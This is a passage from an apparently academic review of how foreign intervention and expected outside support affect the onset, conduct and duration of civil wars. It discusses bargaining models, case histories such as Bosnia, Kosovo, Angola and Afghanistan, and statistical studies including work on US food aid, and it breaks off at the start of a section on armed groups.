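The definition also affects the earlier claim that neither side has much chance of victory after about five years. Linebarger and Enterline add that a negotiated settlement then becomes the most likely ending. But by Fearon and Laitin's count, one side won 57 of the 70 wars fought for control of the central government. The median civil war lasts about seven years, so if wars longer than five years hardly ever ended in victory, victories could not make up four-fifths of the total. That median comes from a different list of wars, so the comparison is inexact, but much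 of the disagreement probably comes from long wars that ended with an agreement between a winner and a loser.

Neither definition suits every purpose. Someone planning a monitoring mission needs to know whether there is an agreement to monitor, while a backer wants to know whether its side achieved its aims. One weakness of Fearon and Laitin's approach is that it takes the rebels' stated aims at face value. A group may call for revolution to attract recruits but be content with land reform and seats in parliament, and their scheme would count it as a loser even if it got both. Several of the categories also require judging how large a concession was.

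### Compromise, massacre and renewed war

A 2009 review of the statistical literature describes a dilemma for interveners. Outside military intervention can lead to compromise, and compromise lowers the risk that the winners will massacre the losers after the war. But compromises are more likely than victories to collapse into new fighting, and they take longer to reach, so more people die in the meantime.

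Whether intervention saves lives then depends on how many people a massacre would kill. Suppose a war kills 2,000 people a year. Without intervention, it ends in victory after five years, with a 10 percent risk of a massacre and a 20 percent risk of a second war that kills 10,000. With intervention, it ends in compromise after eight years, the risk of a massacre falls to 2 percent, and the risk of a second war rises to 40 percent. Excluding massacres, the expected deaths are 12,000 without intervention and 20,000 with it. Since intervention lowers the risk of a massacre by 8 percentage points, it makes up for the extra 8,000 deaths only if a massacre would kill more than 100,000 people.

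Massacres on that scale have happened, but a compromise does not reliably prevent them. In 1993 Rwanda's government and the Tutsi-led rebels signed the Arusha Accords under international supervision. The agreement needed an outside guarantee, but when the genocide began the next year, attackers killed UN peacekeepers, and the UN withdrew most of its force instead of reinforcing it. According to Linebarger and Enterline, a Carnegie commission later concluded that as few as 5,000 peacekeepers could have prevented much of the violence.

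The finding about renewed war is also open to doubt because victory is not always possible. Compromises tend to end wars that neither side could win, and they usually leave two organised forces in place. Such wars might have resumed however they ended. Watts and colleagues report that more than a third of wars resume within five years of ending and roughly half within 25. They also find that, after a foreign intervention, less developed countries are much more likely to return to war, so poverty, rather than the peace terms, could explain some of the failed settlements.

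*Limited Intervention* suggests that the terms of a settlement also matter, because guarantees strong enough to win over armed rivals can make a country ungovernable. The Dayton Accords of 1995 ended the war in Bosnia by giving the Bosnian Serbs enough protection to stop fighting, but they created a state that could barely make decisions. A side that is clearly winning can insist on a more workable arrangement that gives its opponents less protection. Intervention that gives one side this advantage may therefore produce a government that functions better, but it also leaves the losers more exposed to the reprisals a compromise is supposed to prevent.

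## Evidence on what expected support does to rebels and governments

In the bargaining models, expected support can change what rebels and governments demand, and whether they fight, before a backer acts, but records of foreign support begin only when it does. The effect depends on what both sides believe, which researchers cannot observe. Leaders seldom write down how likely they think a foreign army is to arrive, and afterwards they have reasons to give inaccurate accounts of what they expected.

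Researchers measure expected support indirectly. Some use records of past wars to estimate how likely outsiders were to join each one. Others look at foreign governments' statements, lasting ties such as alliances and shared ethnicity, or leaders' actions in particular conflicts.

### Estimating how likely intervention was

Akcinaroglu and Radziszewski (2005), in *Expectations, rivalries, and civil war duration*, study states that are long-running rivals of a government fighting a civil war. They argue that the mere hope of a rival's troops or money can keep rebels from settling, at least until their resources run out.

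They first estimate which conditions make a rival more likely to intervene, which gives each war a predicted probability of rival intervention. They treat this probability as the rebels' expectation, reasoning that rebels judge their prospects by the same conditions. They then use a duration model and find that wars with a higher predicted probability last substantially longer, especially in transparent societies.

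A hypothetical example shows how hope of support could keep rebels fighting. Suppose a settlement today is worth 0.25 to them, a rival's arrival would raise that to 0.5, and they lose 0.02 by fighting for another year. If they think the rival has a 10 percent chance of arriving within the year, their expected gain from waiting is 0.025, which exceeds the loss, so they fight on. At 5 percent, the expected gain is only 0.0125, so they would settle.

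But the example works only because the government's offer stays at 0.25. As in the earlier models, a government that shared the rebels' estimate would raise its offer, so a longer war requires some further obstacle, such as a lower estimate by the government. The result for transparent societies doesn't fit that explanation well, because if open information reaches both sides, it should bring their estimates closer together and make it easier to settle.

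The predicted probability of intervention is a good proxy for rebels' expectations only if the conditions used to predict it prolong wars by changing what rebels believe. A hostile neighbour could prolong a war in other ways, such as by forcing the government to keep much of its army on the border. Rebels may also know of promises or refusals of support that researchers do not. If the resulting errors are random, they would usually make expectations look less important than they are. Elbadawi and Sambanis used a similar predicted probability as a cleaner measure of intervention itself, rather than of rebels' expectations.

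Watanabe (2022), in *Do International Interventions Prolong Civil Conflicts?*, tries to separate the effects of expected and actual intervention by individual states rather than international organisations. Watanabe estimates the probability of each type of intervention in each conflict, then includes those probabilities in a model of conflict duration, along with whether intervention took place. Actual intervention no longer prolongs conflicts when its expected likelihood is held constant.

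This could mean that backers prolong wars mainly because the combatants expect them to intervene. But Watanabe also finds that expectations of intervention may shorten conflicts, the opposite of what Akcinaroglu and Radziszewski found. If Watanabe is right, expectations cannot explain why wars with intervention last longer.

Selection is a simpler explanation. Controlling for the predicted probability of intervention also removes selection on measured conditions, much as matching does. In the earlier example, backers mostly join bloody wars but have no effect on how long any war lasts. If bloody wars and others are equally common, wars with intervention last nine years on average and wars without it six, but the gap disappears among wars with the same predicted probability. A researcher who called that probability "expectation" might conclude that expectations had caused the gap, even if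 nobody in those wars had considered foreign intervention.

The method also has trouble detecting a direct effect of intervention, because it can separate that effect from the effect of expecting intervention only in wars where the prediction was wrong. The better the model predicts intervention, the fewer of these wars there are, so a finding of no direct effect may result from having too few of them.

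### What foreign governments say

Signals from foreign powers are closer to what rebels and governments observe. Thyne (2006), in *Cheap Signals with Costly Consequences*, argues that the effect of these signals depends on how much the foreign power must commit to send them. An alliance, a troop mobilisation or a set of sanctions requires a substantial commitment, so both sides take it seriously. The rebels adjust their demands, the government adjusts its offer, and the risk of war stays the same. A speech requires almost no commitment, so the rebels may take it as a promise while the government dismisses it, and the rebels then demand more than the government will concede.

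Thyne tested this on the outbreak of civil wars. Among signals that committed the sender to little, those hostile to a government made civil war more likely and friendly ones made it less likely. Signals that required a large commitment had no effect.

An earlier conference paper, Thyne's *Good neighbors, bad neighbors, and domestic disputes* (2005), gives a sense of the size of the effect. Thyne used two collections of news events from 1948 to 1992 to score how other states treated each country every year. The score is an average over the country's neighbours and the major powers, on a scale from −10 (most hostile) to +8.3 (friendliest). Thyne added this score to two existing models of civil war onset.

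In the first model, each point towards friendliness lowers the odds that a civil war will begin by about 13 percent. If a country's score fell by four points, its odds would rise by almost 80 percent, which would raise a typical annual risk of 1.7 percent to about 3 percent. The margin of error is wide, however, and the true reduction per point could be from less than 1 percent to 25 percent.

The evidence that costly signals have no effect is weaker. In the second model, a military dispute with another state is associated with a 58 percent higher rate of civil war onset. This estimate is not statistically significant, but the data are compatible with anything from a modest reduction to a tripling of the rate. In the 2005 paper, Thyne also predicted that military disputes would make civil war more likely and that trade would make it less likely, but found no significant effect of either.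 In the article a year later, Thyne presented the absence of such effects as an implication of bargaining theory. Those two results are therefore not an independent test of the theory, although the article also tests it on new evidence, using measures of sanctions, mobilisation and alliances.

The event scores also don't measure talk alone, because they average military acts together with speeches. Thyne uses a one-year lag to keep the civil war from causing the hostility, but foreign governments could still turn against a regime years before it collapses.

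Misunderstanding alone does not easily explain why friendly words to a government make war less likely. If vague promises can mislead rebels into asking for too much, they should also mislead governments into offering too little, and both mistakes should make war more likely. Thyne's results fit better if rebels pay close attention to what foreigners say and governments do not change their offers much in response.

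A misleading promise of support works longer when its audience learns slowly. Akcinaroglu, Bora and Radziszewski (2024), in *External Interventions*, simulated warring parties who hear signals about a possible intervention and revise their beliefs. Bluffing worked best when both sides began with inaccurate expectations and updated them slowly. The paper applies the model to El Salvador, the Warsaw Uprising and the negotiations over South Vietnam. The simulation shows what follows from its rules and does not measure how often real bluffs succeed. If the rules are roughly right, empty promises should be most dangerous when they come from a power with no local record of keeping or breaking its word.

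#### Restraint in the hope of aid

Expecting support may also change how rebels fight. *Diplomatic Statements and the Strategic Use of Terrorism in Civil Wars* (Levy, Dudley and colleagues, 2024) models a rebel group that divides its attacks between soldiers and civilians, and a foreign power that sympathises with the group but would be embarrassed to arm people who kill civilians.

Let *m* be the cost of attacking military targets relative to attacking civilians. Without aid, the group directs a share *m*/(1 + *m*) of its attacks at civilians. Aid lowers the cost of military attacks, and an amount *p* of aid reduces this share to *m*/(1 + *m* + *p*). If *m* is 0.6 and *p* is 0.4, for example, the share falls from 37.5 to 30 percent.

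A public statement of support brings about part of this change before any aid arrives. It draws attention to the group, so anyone who later sends aid will have to answer for what the group does now. The rebels therefore attack fewer civilian targets, because restraint makes the foreign power willing to send more aid. The statement can have this effect even if the speaker gives up nothing by making it and is not the eventual backer.

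Levy and colleagues tested the model on United Nations resolutions about countries in civil war between 1975 and 2009. Two months after a resolution that favoured the rebels or criticised the government, the share of rebel attacks aimed at civilians was about 6 percentage points lower. The share was 11 points lower when rebels had foreign troops on their side and 9 points lower when they had foreign money, but weapons made no clear difference.

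The results for troops and money are more robust, but they concern aid that rebels already had. The result for resolutions is the one that concerns expected aid, and it disappears when Levy and colleagues use a delay other than two months. They had no theoretical reason to prefer that delay. The result also disappears when they measure violence with UCDP's records instead of a terrorism database. Security Council resolutions have a statistically significant effect, unlike those of the General Assembly, which fits the theory if rebels think the council's members are more likely to follow a resolution with aid.

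Levy and colleagues also describe the African National Congress (ANC), which fought white minority rule in South Africa. The UN General Assembly recognised it as a legitimate representative of South Africans in 1973. In 1980 the ANC declared that it would observe the Geneva Conventions, and in 1985 it adopted a code of conduct for its fighters. Wider support followed, including an American sanctions law in 1986 and Swedish contributions that eventually exceeded those of the Soviet Union.

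The order of events fits the model, but the seven-year gap between recognition and the declaration is much longer than the two months in the statistics. The ANC also sought support at home. Its code required fighters to behave so that the people would trust them, and a movement that hoped to govern South Africa would have wanted that trust even without foreign aid.

### Protectors and ethnic kin

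Some countries have a powerful protector for decades, so people there can form expectations about what it would do in a civil war. Cunningham (2016), in *Preventing Civil War*, argues that a large enough intervention would leave rebels almost no chance of winning. This prospect deters rebellion but also frees the government to repress. The repression creates new grievances, which people express in ways other than civil war.

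Cunningham tests whether states that are subordinate to a stronger state have fewer civil wars, more repression and more dissent of other kinds. The evidence supports all three predictions.

The three findings are more persuasive together than separately. If protectors simply chose calm, well-run countries, there would be fewer civil wars, but no obvious reason for more repression and unrest. Peacetime military aid is harder to rule out as an explanation for all three. A protector may train and equip the police and army, which would make repression easier and rebellion harder whether or not anyone expected foreign troops. Expected rescue and a well-armed state usually occur together, so their effects are hard to separate using cross-national data.

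The prospect of intervention can also restrain governments, if the likely intervener favours the rebels. *Conflict externalization and the quest for peace* (Galindo-Silva, 2020) models a government whose attacks on rebels might bring in a neighbour sympathetic to them. If the neighbour joins, the government can no longer win.

Suppose a strong government has an 80 percent chance of defeating the rebels if it answers their attacks and a 50 percent chance if it holds back. It will hold back once the risk of intervention exceeds 37.5 percent, because at that risk answering also gives it a 50 percent chance of winning (80 percent of the remaining 62.5 percent). A weaker government, with chances of 40 and 10 percent, will hold back only if the risk exceeds 75 percent. Holding back would cut its chance of winning by three quarters, so a moderate risk of intervention does not deter it. If the government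 would not attack even after the rebels did, neither side attacks in the model, because the rebels would lose more by fighting than they would gain.

Galindo-Silva uses this to explain Colombia's peace process. In 2012 the government opened talks with the FARC, the country's largest rebel group, after a military campaign had badly damaged it. Many observers had expected a few more years of war and then a government victory. In Galindo-Silva's account, the government chose to negotiate because pursuing the rebels further risked a conflict with Venezuela. The two sides reached a peace deal in 2016. This is one case, and a government might also negotiate with a weakened enemy because hunting down the last few thousand guerrillas is slow and expensive.

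The effect of expected intervention depends largely on what would trigger it. In Galindo-Silva's model, only a government attack can bring in the neighbour, so the rebels gain nothing by attacking first. If a rebel attack could also bring it in, war would always be possible, even with a high risk of intervention.

Ethnic kin across a border are another lasting source of expected help. Lars-Erik Cederman and colleagues, in a 2013 article in *International Organization*, found that the risk of conflict is highest for kin groups of intermediate size. Small groups abroad can offer little help, and very large ones give the government reason to be careful. Kuperman's moral hazard argument likewise depends on help being moderately likely.

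A study that measured only whether a minority had kin abroad could miss this pattern. But kin also shelter refugees, sell weapons and join the fighting, so the rise in the middle of the range may partly reflect actual rather than expected help. The fall at the top is better evidence about expectations, because outsiders cannot have helped in a war that never started.

### Bosnia, Kosovo and the minority that did not rebel

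Case histories can get closer to what leaders believed. Kuperman applies the moral hazard argument to Bosnia and Kosovo.

Bosnia was a Yugoslav republic of Muslims, Serbs and Croats. In early 1992 its Muslim-led government sought independence, which most Bosnian Serbs opposed. Kuperman argues that Muslim leaders knew better-armed Serb forces were likely to respond with violence, but went ahead because they expected foreign recognition to bring protection. The war killed about 100,000 people. NATO did not begin its main bombing campaign against Bosnian Serb forces until August 1995, a month after those forces massacred about 8,000 Muslim men and boys at Srebrenica.

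In Kosovo, a mostly Albanian province of Serbia, Albanians resisted Serbian rule peacefully for most of the 1990s. The Kosovo Liberation Army (KLA) then began to attack Serbian police and officials. Kuperman argues that the KLA expected reprisals against Albanian civilians and hoped they would lead NATO to intervene. NATO began bombing Serbia in March 1999. During the bombing, Serbian forces drove hundreds of thousands of Albanians from Kosovo, before withdrawing that June.

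The critics do not all hold the same position. *Gambling on Humanitarian Intervention*, a volume by Crawford, Kuperman and colleagues, includes Kuperman's argument and several replies, including Jon Western's chapter "Illusions of Moral Hazard".

One reply is that repression came first. Serbia took away Kosovo's autonomy in 1989 and dismissed many Albanians from public jobs, long before the KLA was a serious force. In Bosnia, Serb leaders were already arming and setting up their own regions in 1991, so Muslims could not count on safety if they stayed in a Serbian-dominated Yugoslavia.

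Bílková, in *Some Caution, Please*, proposes adding the probability of genocidal violence to the theory. To see why this matters, suppose a group's leaders value independence at 1, a crushed rebellion at −0.3 and submission at 0.1. They rebel only if they think the chance of a successful rescue is above 31 percent. If they expect persecution whatever they do, the value of submission falls to −0.2, and a chance of 8 percent is enough. They still need some hope of rescue in the second case, but the expected persecution is the main reason they rebel.

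Repression does not explain the timing of the armed revolt in Kosovo very well, because it had been severe for years beforehand. The 1995 agreement that ended the Bosnian war gave the Serbs who had fought there their own republic within Bosnia but gave nothing to Kosovo's Albanians, who had been peaceful. This suggested that outsiders rewarded violence, which supports Kuperman's argument. But in 1997 the Albanian state collapsed and looters emptied its arsenals, which would have made rebellion easier even if nobody had expected NATO to intervene.

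Another reply is that leaders had good reasons to doubt that help would arrive. Outside powers had not stopped the war in Croatia in 1991, and Bosnia's government knew it. As late as February 1998 an American envoy called the KLA a terrorist group. Kuperman's argument requires only that leaders saw some chance of rescue, so these doubts do not refute it. But the smaller the chance they saw, the more desperate they must have been to act on it, which again makes repression part of the explanation.

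Leaders' later accounts are also uncertain evidence. A guerrilla commander whose side won with NATO's help has reason to claim that intervention was always the plan, and a defeated commander has reason to blame foreigners for false promises. Documents and statements from before the outcome was known are better evidence.

Erin Jenne's 2004 article on minority demands in Yugoslavia avoids some of these difficulties by comparing its main case, the Hungarian minority in Vojvodina, with the Albanians in Kosovo. Both Serbian provinces lost their autonomy at the end of the 1980s, and both minorities faced pressure from the same nationalist government, but the Hungarians did not rebel. Jenne argues that minorities raise their demands when an outside patron signals that it will support them, even if their own government is offering protection. Without such a signal, they tend to accommodate the government,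 even a repressive one. Hungary gave ethnic Hungarians in Serbia little reason to expect intervention.

The argument rests on changes over time as well as differences between groups. If a minority's demands rise and fall with its patron's signals while its wealth, numbers and grievances stay much the same, those conditions cannot be the cause of the changes. The contrast with Kosovo is weaker evidence because Hungarians were about a sixth of Vojvodina's population, while Albanians were about four-fifths of Kosovo's. The Hungarians therefore had much less chance of controlling their province, with or without a patron. A patron may also signal support because a minority has already become more radical.

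Kuperman proposes changing what outsiders reward. In slides for *Mitigating the Moral Hazard of Humanitarian Intervention*, his suggestions include refusing to intervene for rebels unless the state's retaliation is grossly disproportionate, and spending heavily to persuade states to meet the legitimate grievances of non-violent groups. The second suggestion would have applied to Kosovo before 1996. The first would give rebels who want a rescue a reason to provoke a massacre instead of a smaller reprisal. The ANC, by contrast, had a reason to avoid attacking civilians, because such attacks would have made it harder for its foreign supporters to help.

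### Which predictions hold up

The prediction that expected support raises demands has the strongest evidence from case studies and needs the fewest assumptions. In almost every bargaining model, a group with a likely backer asks for more, and the minorities Jenne studied did the same. The evidence that demands turn into rebellion is more mixed. Thyne found that hostile signals are associated with more civil war, and Cederman found the same for middle-sized kin groups, but Cetinyan found that weak groups rebel about as often as strong ones. Expected help seems to cause rebellion mainly when the government doubts that it will come or will not make concessions in response.

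There is good evidence that expected support for the government deters rebellion, although fewer wars come with more repression. The evidence that the threat of intervention restrains governments is weaker, and the threat probably has to be strong to work. Of the four claims, the least secure is that expectations alone prolong wars. The findings of Akcinaroglu and Radziszewski and of Watanabe point in opposite directions, and both depend on a predicted probability of intervention that is also associated with wars that would have been long anyway.

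## What happens when outside support starts or stops

Backers do not choose their wars at random, which makes it hard to compare wars that have outside support with wars that don't. Looking at a sudden change of support within one war avoids part of this problem. The country's mountains, ethnic groups and history are the same the month after a backer leaves as the month before, so they cannot explain why a war that had gone on for 15 years ended in its sixteenth.

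A start or stop in outside support resembles an experiment only if its cause lies outside the war. A government that cuts aid to a foreign client because its own economy is collapsing comes close to meeting this condition. If it drops the client because the client is losing, the effect of the cut is hard to isolate, since the client might have been defeated anyway. The two sides must also not expect the change, or they will adjust before it happens, and nothing else important should change in the same months. Few real cases meet all these conditions.

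### Thirty wars drawn at random

Fearon and Laitin wrote short histories of the 139 civil wars since 1945 listed by the Political Instability Task Force, a research group funded by the US government. They then drew 30 at random, which kept them from picking cases that suited their argument. Eight of the 30 were still going when they wrote. The other 22 count as 23 wars that had ended, because Fearon and Laitin treat the Shiite and Kurdish revolts in Iraq after 1991 as two wars.

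By their reading, a change in foreign support helped to end 15 of the 23. In nine of these, a backer left, cut its aid or broke a promise to help. In five, a backer joined or gave more. Both happened in Morocco's war with Polisario.

Soviet entry into Hungary's civil war in 1956 ended it quickly. In October the secret police fired on protesters in Budapest, and rebels and some army units fired back. After Prime Minister Imre Nagy took Hungary out of the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet-led military alliance, the Soviet Union sent in 200,000 troops and 2,500 tanks and crushed the revolt. The war lasted less than a month, so intervention does not always lengthen civil wars, even if it does on average.

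Mozambique's civil war ended after outside funding for the rebels stopped. Rhodesia's white government had created the rebel group, Renamo, to punish Mozambique for helping black rebels in Rhodesia. When that government fell, South Africa took over paying for Renamo, and it continued unofficially after promising in 1984 to stop. The money ran out as apartheid ended, and Renamo's leaders asked the United Nations to monitor a settlement, which came in 1992. Fearon and Laitin note that most experts on the country thought Renamo had been building up civilian support, so the rebellion was not about to lose when South Africa stopped funding it.

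The study assessed all 23 cases for whether the change in outside support had a cause outside the war. It counts 14 such cases in one passage and 16 in another. Including Hungary is questionable because Moscow invaded in response to the revolt's success, even though the invasion plainly decided the result.

Fifteen out of 23 is probably too high for civil wars in general. The project's research assistant, Jennifer Bernal, read the histories of all the wars that had ended and judged that changes in foreign support had significantly influenced 35 percent of the endings. Her figure for the random sample was 50 percent, so the sample happened to include unusually many such wars. Coders also disagree. Bernal thought the loss of American support for Fulgencio Batista's government helped Fidel Castro win in Cuba, but Fearon and Laitin did not.

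Counting endings also does not show how often support changes while a war goes on. Suppose the 23 wars lasted 200 years in all. If support changed in 30 of those years, wars ended in half the years with a change and in about 5 percent of the others. If it changed in 150 of them, wars ended in 10 percent of the years with a change and 16 percent of the others, and a change would seem to make an ending less likely. Fearon and Laitin write that their histories contain no significant change in support without an ending, but Renamo survived the loss of its first backer. In Burma, the hill-tribe rebels lost American and Thai support in the 1990s, and some of them were still fighting more than a decade later. American forces helped drive the Taliban from Kabul in 2001, but the Afghan war continued.

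### Angola, 1975 to 2002

Angola became independent from Portugal in November 1975 with rival movements already at war. The MPLA held the capital, Luanda, and became the government. Its main opponent was UNITA, led by Jonas Savimbi. A third movement, the FNLA, collapsed early. Four foreign powers supported the two sides at various times over the next 15 years, and each limited its help.

| Backer | Side | What it gave | Where it stopped |
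|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union | MPLA | Weapons, money, advisers | Left most of the ground fighting to Angolans and Cubans |
| Cuba | MPLA | Up to about 50,000 troops | Kept most of them well north of the Namibian border until 1988 |
| South Africa | UNITA | Troops, air support, weapons | Did not try to reach Luanda again after 1976 |
| United States | UNITA | Money and weapons, including anti-aircraft missiles from 1986 | Sent no combat troops; Congress banned covert aid from 1976 to 1985 |

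Anderson uses Angola as a detailed example of backers who try harder to avoid losing than to win. Rubin and Malone (2024) write in *Foreign Sponsorship of Armed Groups and Civil War* that American and South African help for UNITA triggered Soviet and Cuban help for the MPLA, which roughly preserved the balance. The order of events is disputed, since Soviet weapons and Cuban advisers reached Angola before South Africa's main invasion. Backers also had reasons besides fear of a wider war to limit their support. Congress banned aid to Angola's rebels soon after the American defeat in Vietnam, when few of its members wanted another distant commitment.

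Restraint weakened in 1987, when a government offensive against UNITA drew in South African troops and the armies fought for months around the town of Cuito Cuanavale. *International System and Technologies of Rebellion* (Kalyvas and Balcells 2010) cites a description of the battle as the largest conventional land battle in Africa since the Second World War. Cuba then sent reinforcements and moved troops towards the Namibian border, which made a direct war between Cuba and South Africa a real possibility.

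In December 1988 Angola, Cuba and South Africa signed an accord in New York under which South Africa would let Namibia, which it ruled, become independent, and Cuba would bring its troops home from Angola by mid-1991. South Africa had fought in Angola largely to keep Namibian rebels from using bases there, so it could accept a deal that left the Angolan war unsettled. UNITA, the rebel group fighting Angola's government, did not sign. The United States kept arming UNITA and the Soviet Union kept arming the government, and the civil war continued for more than two years after the accord.

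The remaining support ended with the Cold War. The Soviet economy was failing and the superpowers had little left to compete over, so both pressed the sides they backed to settle. In May 1991 the government and UNITA signed a peace agreement at Bicesse in Portugal that provided for a ceasefire, a single army and elections. Both superpowers agreed to stop supplying weapons. Fighting largely stopped for nearly a year and a half.

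The sequence suggests that weapons and money did more than foreign soldiers to keep this war going, since fighting continued after the foreign armies left and the end of superpower aid coincided with a ceasefire. This is only one case, however, and by 1991 both sides were also exhausted after 16 years of war.

The peace failed after the elections of September 1992. The MPLA won the parliamentary vote, and its presidential candidate led Savimbi by about nine points in the first round. Savimbi alleged fraud, and full-scale war resumed within weeks. Fearon and Laitin mention Angola as a case where both sides gambled on winning a UN-sponsored election because it would take less time and fewer resources than winning the war. On this view, neither side expected to share power afterwards, so the loser would fight if it could. UNITA was able to fight because it had kept much of its army intact and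 the UN had sent only a few hundred observers.

Foreign backers had also withdrawn support from both sides at about the same time, so neither gained a decisive advantage. According to Kalyvas and Balcells, UNITA attacked with conventional forces and captured several cities after the government had lost its Soviet patron. By then each side had its own income, the government from offshore oil and UNITA from diamonds. The war paused after another agreement in 1994, resumed in 1998 and ended in 2002, soon after government troops killed Savimbi.

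### Afghanistan after the Soviet withdrawal

In Afghanistan, too, foreign troops left before foreign aid ended. The last Soviet troops withdrew in February 1989, and many observers expected President Najibullah's government to fall within months. Moscow continued to send weapons, fuel and money, and the government lasted three years. The superpowers agreed to stop supplying arms from January 1992, and the Soviet Union dissolved just before that date. Militias that Najibullah could no longer pay changed sides, and the government fell in April.

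Unlike Angola's government, Najibullah's had no oil revenue to replace its backer's support. After the rebels won, the groups that had fought the Soviet army fought one another, and Pakistan's support later helped the Taliban take most of the country. In Fearon and Laitin's list, a new Afghan war starts in 1992, so a researcher who used it would record that a war ended soon after a backer left, even though people in Kabul were about to live through some of the worst shelling in the city's history.

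### The end of the Cold War as a shock

Angola and Afghanistan were among many countries that lost superpower support at about the same time. Kalyvas and Balcells treat the Soviet collapse in 1991 as a single shock and compare the civil wars that began before and after it. They classify 147 wars by the weapons each side used in its first year.

| Type of war | Began 1944–1990 (101 wars) | Began 1991–2004 (46 wars) |
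|---|---|---|
| Irregular: the rebels have only light weapons and the state has heavy ones | 66% | 26% |
| Conventional: both sides have artillery and armour | 28% | 48% |
| Symmetric non-conventional: neither side has heavy weapons | 6% | 26% |

The fall in irregular, or guerrilla, wars is about as large when Kalyvas and Balcells control for income, terrain and whether the war was ethnic. They argue that superpower aid strengthened both governments and rebels but mattered more to rebels, because some groups could not have sustained a guerrilla campaign without it. Soviet help included weapons, training and contact with revolutionaries from other countries. When it stopped, some would-be rebels became too weak to fight at all, and some governments became so weak that poorly armed militias could challenge them. The break-up of the Soviet Union and Yugoslavia left opposing sides with tanks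 and artillery.

This evidence is about how people fight civil wars and bears on duration only indirectly. Kalyvas and Balcells cite their preliminary finding that irregular wars last longer than the other types. If irregular wars lasted ten years on average and the others five, the change in the mix of types would cut the overall average from 8.3 years to 6.3. The end of the Cold War did not clearly make civil wars rarer. Kalyvas and Balcells repeat an earlier analysis of all civil wars together and also find no effect on the chance of one beginning.

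Kalyvas and Balcells also followed the ten irregular wars under way when the Cold War ended, which comes closer to testing what happens when support stops. The wars in El Salvador, Guatemala, Nicaragua and Mozambique ended, while those in Afghanistan, Angola and Somalia continued in another form. Guerrilla war went on in Cambodia, Peru and Colombia, which Kalyvas and Balcells attribute to the rebels' reliance on domestic resources. That explanation fits Colombia and Peru well but Cambodia less well, because China and Thailand had helped the Khmer Rouge rebels throughout the 1980s.

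The comparison cannot isolate the effect of foreign support because too much else changed around 1991. Communism lost its appeal as a cause to fight for, and more than a dozen new states appeared, several of them with disputed borders. White rule in South Africa also ended within a few years of the Cold War. Kalyvas and Balcells count Mozambique's peace as a direct result of the end of the Cold War, while Fearon and Laitin attribute it mainly to the end of white rule, and comparing dates cannot separate the two explanations.

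### American harvests and food aid

A shock that comes every year would solve this problem, because researchers could compare many good years with many bad ones. Nunn and Qian (2014), in *US Food Aid and Civil Conflict*, proposed the American wheat harvest as such a shock. The US government bought wheat from farmers at a set price, accumulated a surplus in good years and shipped much of it abroad as food aid the following year. Good weather in Kansas has no obvious connection with fighting in Africa or Asia except through its effect on wheat.

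Their instrument multiplies the previous year's American harvest by the share of years between 1971 and 2006 in which a country received any US food aid. They test whether conflict rises more after big harvests in countries that regularly receive this aid than in countries that seldom do. The data cover 125 countries outside the OECD, a group of mostly rich states. They count a conflict in a given year if it killed at least 25 people in battle that year.

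A simple comparison finds no significant link between food aid and conflict. The instrumented estimate is that each additional 1,000 tonnes of wheat aid raises the chance of civil conflict in a given year by 0.25 percentage points. For a country receiving the average amount of aid, a 10 percent increase would raise that chance from 17.6 to 18.3 percent.

Nunn and Qian then separate new conflicts from continuing ones. They find that aid has no clear effect on whether conflicts begin, but makes existing conflicts less likely to end. These estimates are small. In a typical year 18.5 percent of ongoing conflicts end, and an additional 1,000 tonnes of aid lowers this by between 0.04 and 0.07 percentage points. Doubling the average country's aid, an increase of about 27,600 tonnes, would therefore lengthen the average conflict from 5.4 years to between 5.8 and 6. Nunn and Qian call these results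 highly significant, but only one of their three estimates clearly passes the usual threshold for statistical significance.

The duration estimates are also too small to account for the main result. By the main estimate, doubling the average country's food aid would raise the share of years with conflict from under 18 percent to almost 25 percent. Longer conflicts alone would raise it only to about 19 percent. Either food aid also starts conflicts, which the data are too imprecise to rule out, or one of the estimates is wrong.

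Theft is the most likely reason food aid would prolong a civil war. During Nigeria's war with the breakaway region of Biafra in the late 1960s, the rebel leader Odumegwu Ojukwu let aid in only on his own planes. He charged the aid agencies for the flights and filled the spare space with weapons. Nunn and Qian cite an estimate that the aid prolonged the war by 12 to 16 months. They also describe governments that took food aid for their own supporters. Because either side can seize food aid, this evidence may not apply to a backer that arms one side.

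#### The objection about shared trends

Christian and Barrett (2022), in *Spurious Regressions and Panel IV Estimation*, argue that the 36 years of harvests are not 36 separate experiments, because both the instrument and conflict change slowly. The correlation between one year's value and the next is above 0.9 for the instrument and above 0.75 for conflict. Over 36 years, series like these may rise and fall only once or twice, so they can easily move together by chance.

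Suppose wheat harvests were large in the 1980s and early 1990s, and conflict was common in the same years for unrelated reasons, such as falling commodity prices. If the regular recipients of American aid were also the poorest countries and suffered most from the fall in prices, conflict would rise most among them. The estimated effect of wheat aid would then include this additional conflict. Comparing regular with occasional recipients removes a trend only if the trend affects both groups equally.

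In an earlier version, *Revisiting the effect of food aid on conflict*, Christian and Barrett ran simulations in which they knew the true effect of aid. Nunn and Qian's method made aid look harmful even when it had no effect or reduced conflict. Nunn and Qian's estimate is therefore weak evidence that aid prolongs wars, though the simulations don't show that food aid is harmless. Their idea of looking for a cause in the donor country remains sound.

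### Military aid in Colombia and foreign armies in Congo

Oeindrila Dube and Suresh Naidu's *Bases, Bullets, and Ballots* (2015) studies American military aid to Colombia. The aid went largely to an army that operated from fixed bases, so the study compares municipalities with and without a base as aid rose and fell. To avoid mistaking aid sent in response to violence for a cause of it, Dube and Naidu use changes in American military aid to countries outside Latin America as an instrument for aid to Colombia.

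The study found that when American military aid rose, attacks by right-wing paramilitaries increased more in municipalities with bases than in those without, while guerrilla attacks showed no such difference. It attributes this to some of the aid leaking to the paramilitaries, who often worked with the army. The estimate covers only violence. Comparing municipalities cannot show whether aid lengthened the war, because the whole country was in the same one. Christian and Barrett's concern also applies here, because American military aid moves in long waves and paramilitary violence near bases could have followed a similar path for other reasons.

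In *Networks in Conflict* (2017), Michael König and co-authors examine what would happen if foreign forces left the Second Congo War, which drew in the armies of several neighbouring states. They map dozens of armed groups as allies or enemies. They then use rainfall in each group's home area, which affects how much that group fights, to estimate how other groups respond. Groups fight more when their enemies do and less when their allies do, since an ally's effort partly replaces their own.

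König and colleagues use these estimates to simulate the war without its foreign armies, and they predict less violence. Because the estimates come from variation in rainfall and not from any actual withdrawal, the prediction depends on their model of how groups react. It too is about the amount of fighting, and a less violent war may last just as long.

### Which armed groups reach civil war at all

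Most of this evidence covers conflicts that were already large enough to be listed as civil wars. If foreign help turns small armed groups into serious rebellions, studies based on those lists miss its most important effect. Rubin and Malone examine 1,198 armed groups active between 1970 and 2012, most of which never fought a civil war. They pair each group with the state it fought and classify a pair as a civil war if there was an organised campaign with at least 25 battle deaths in a year.

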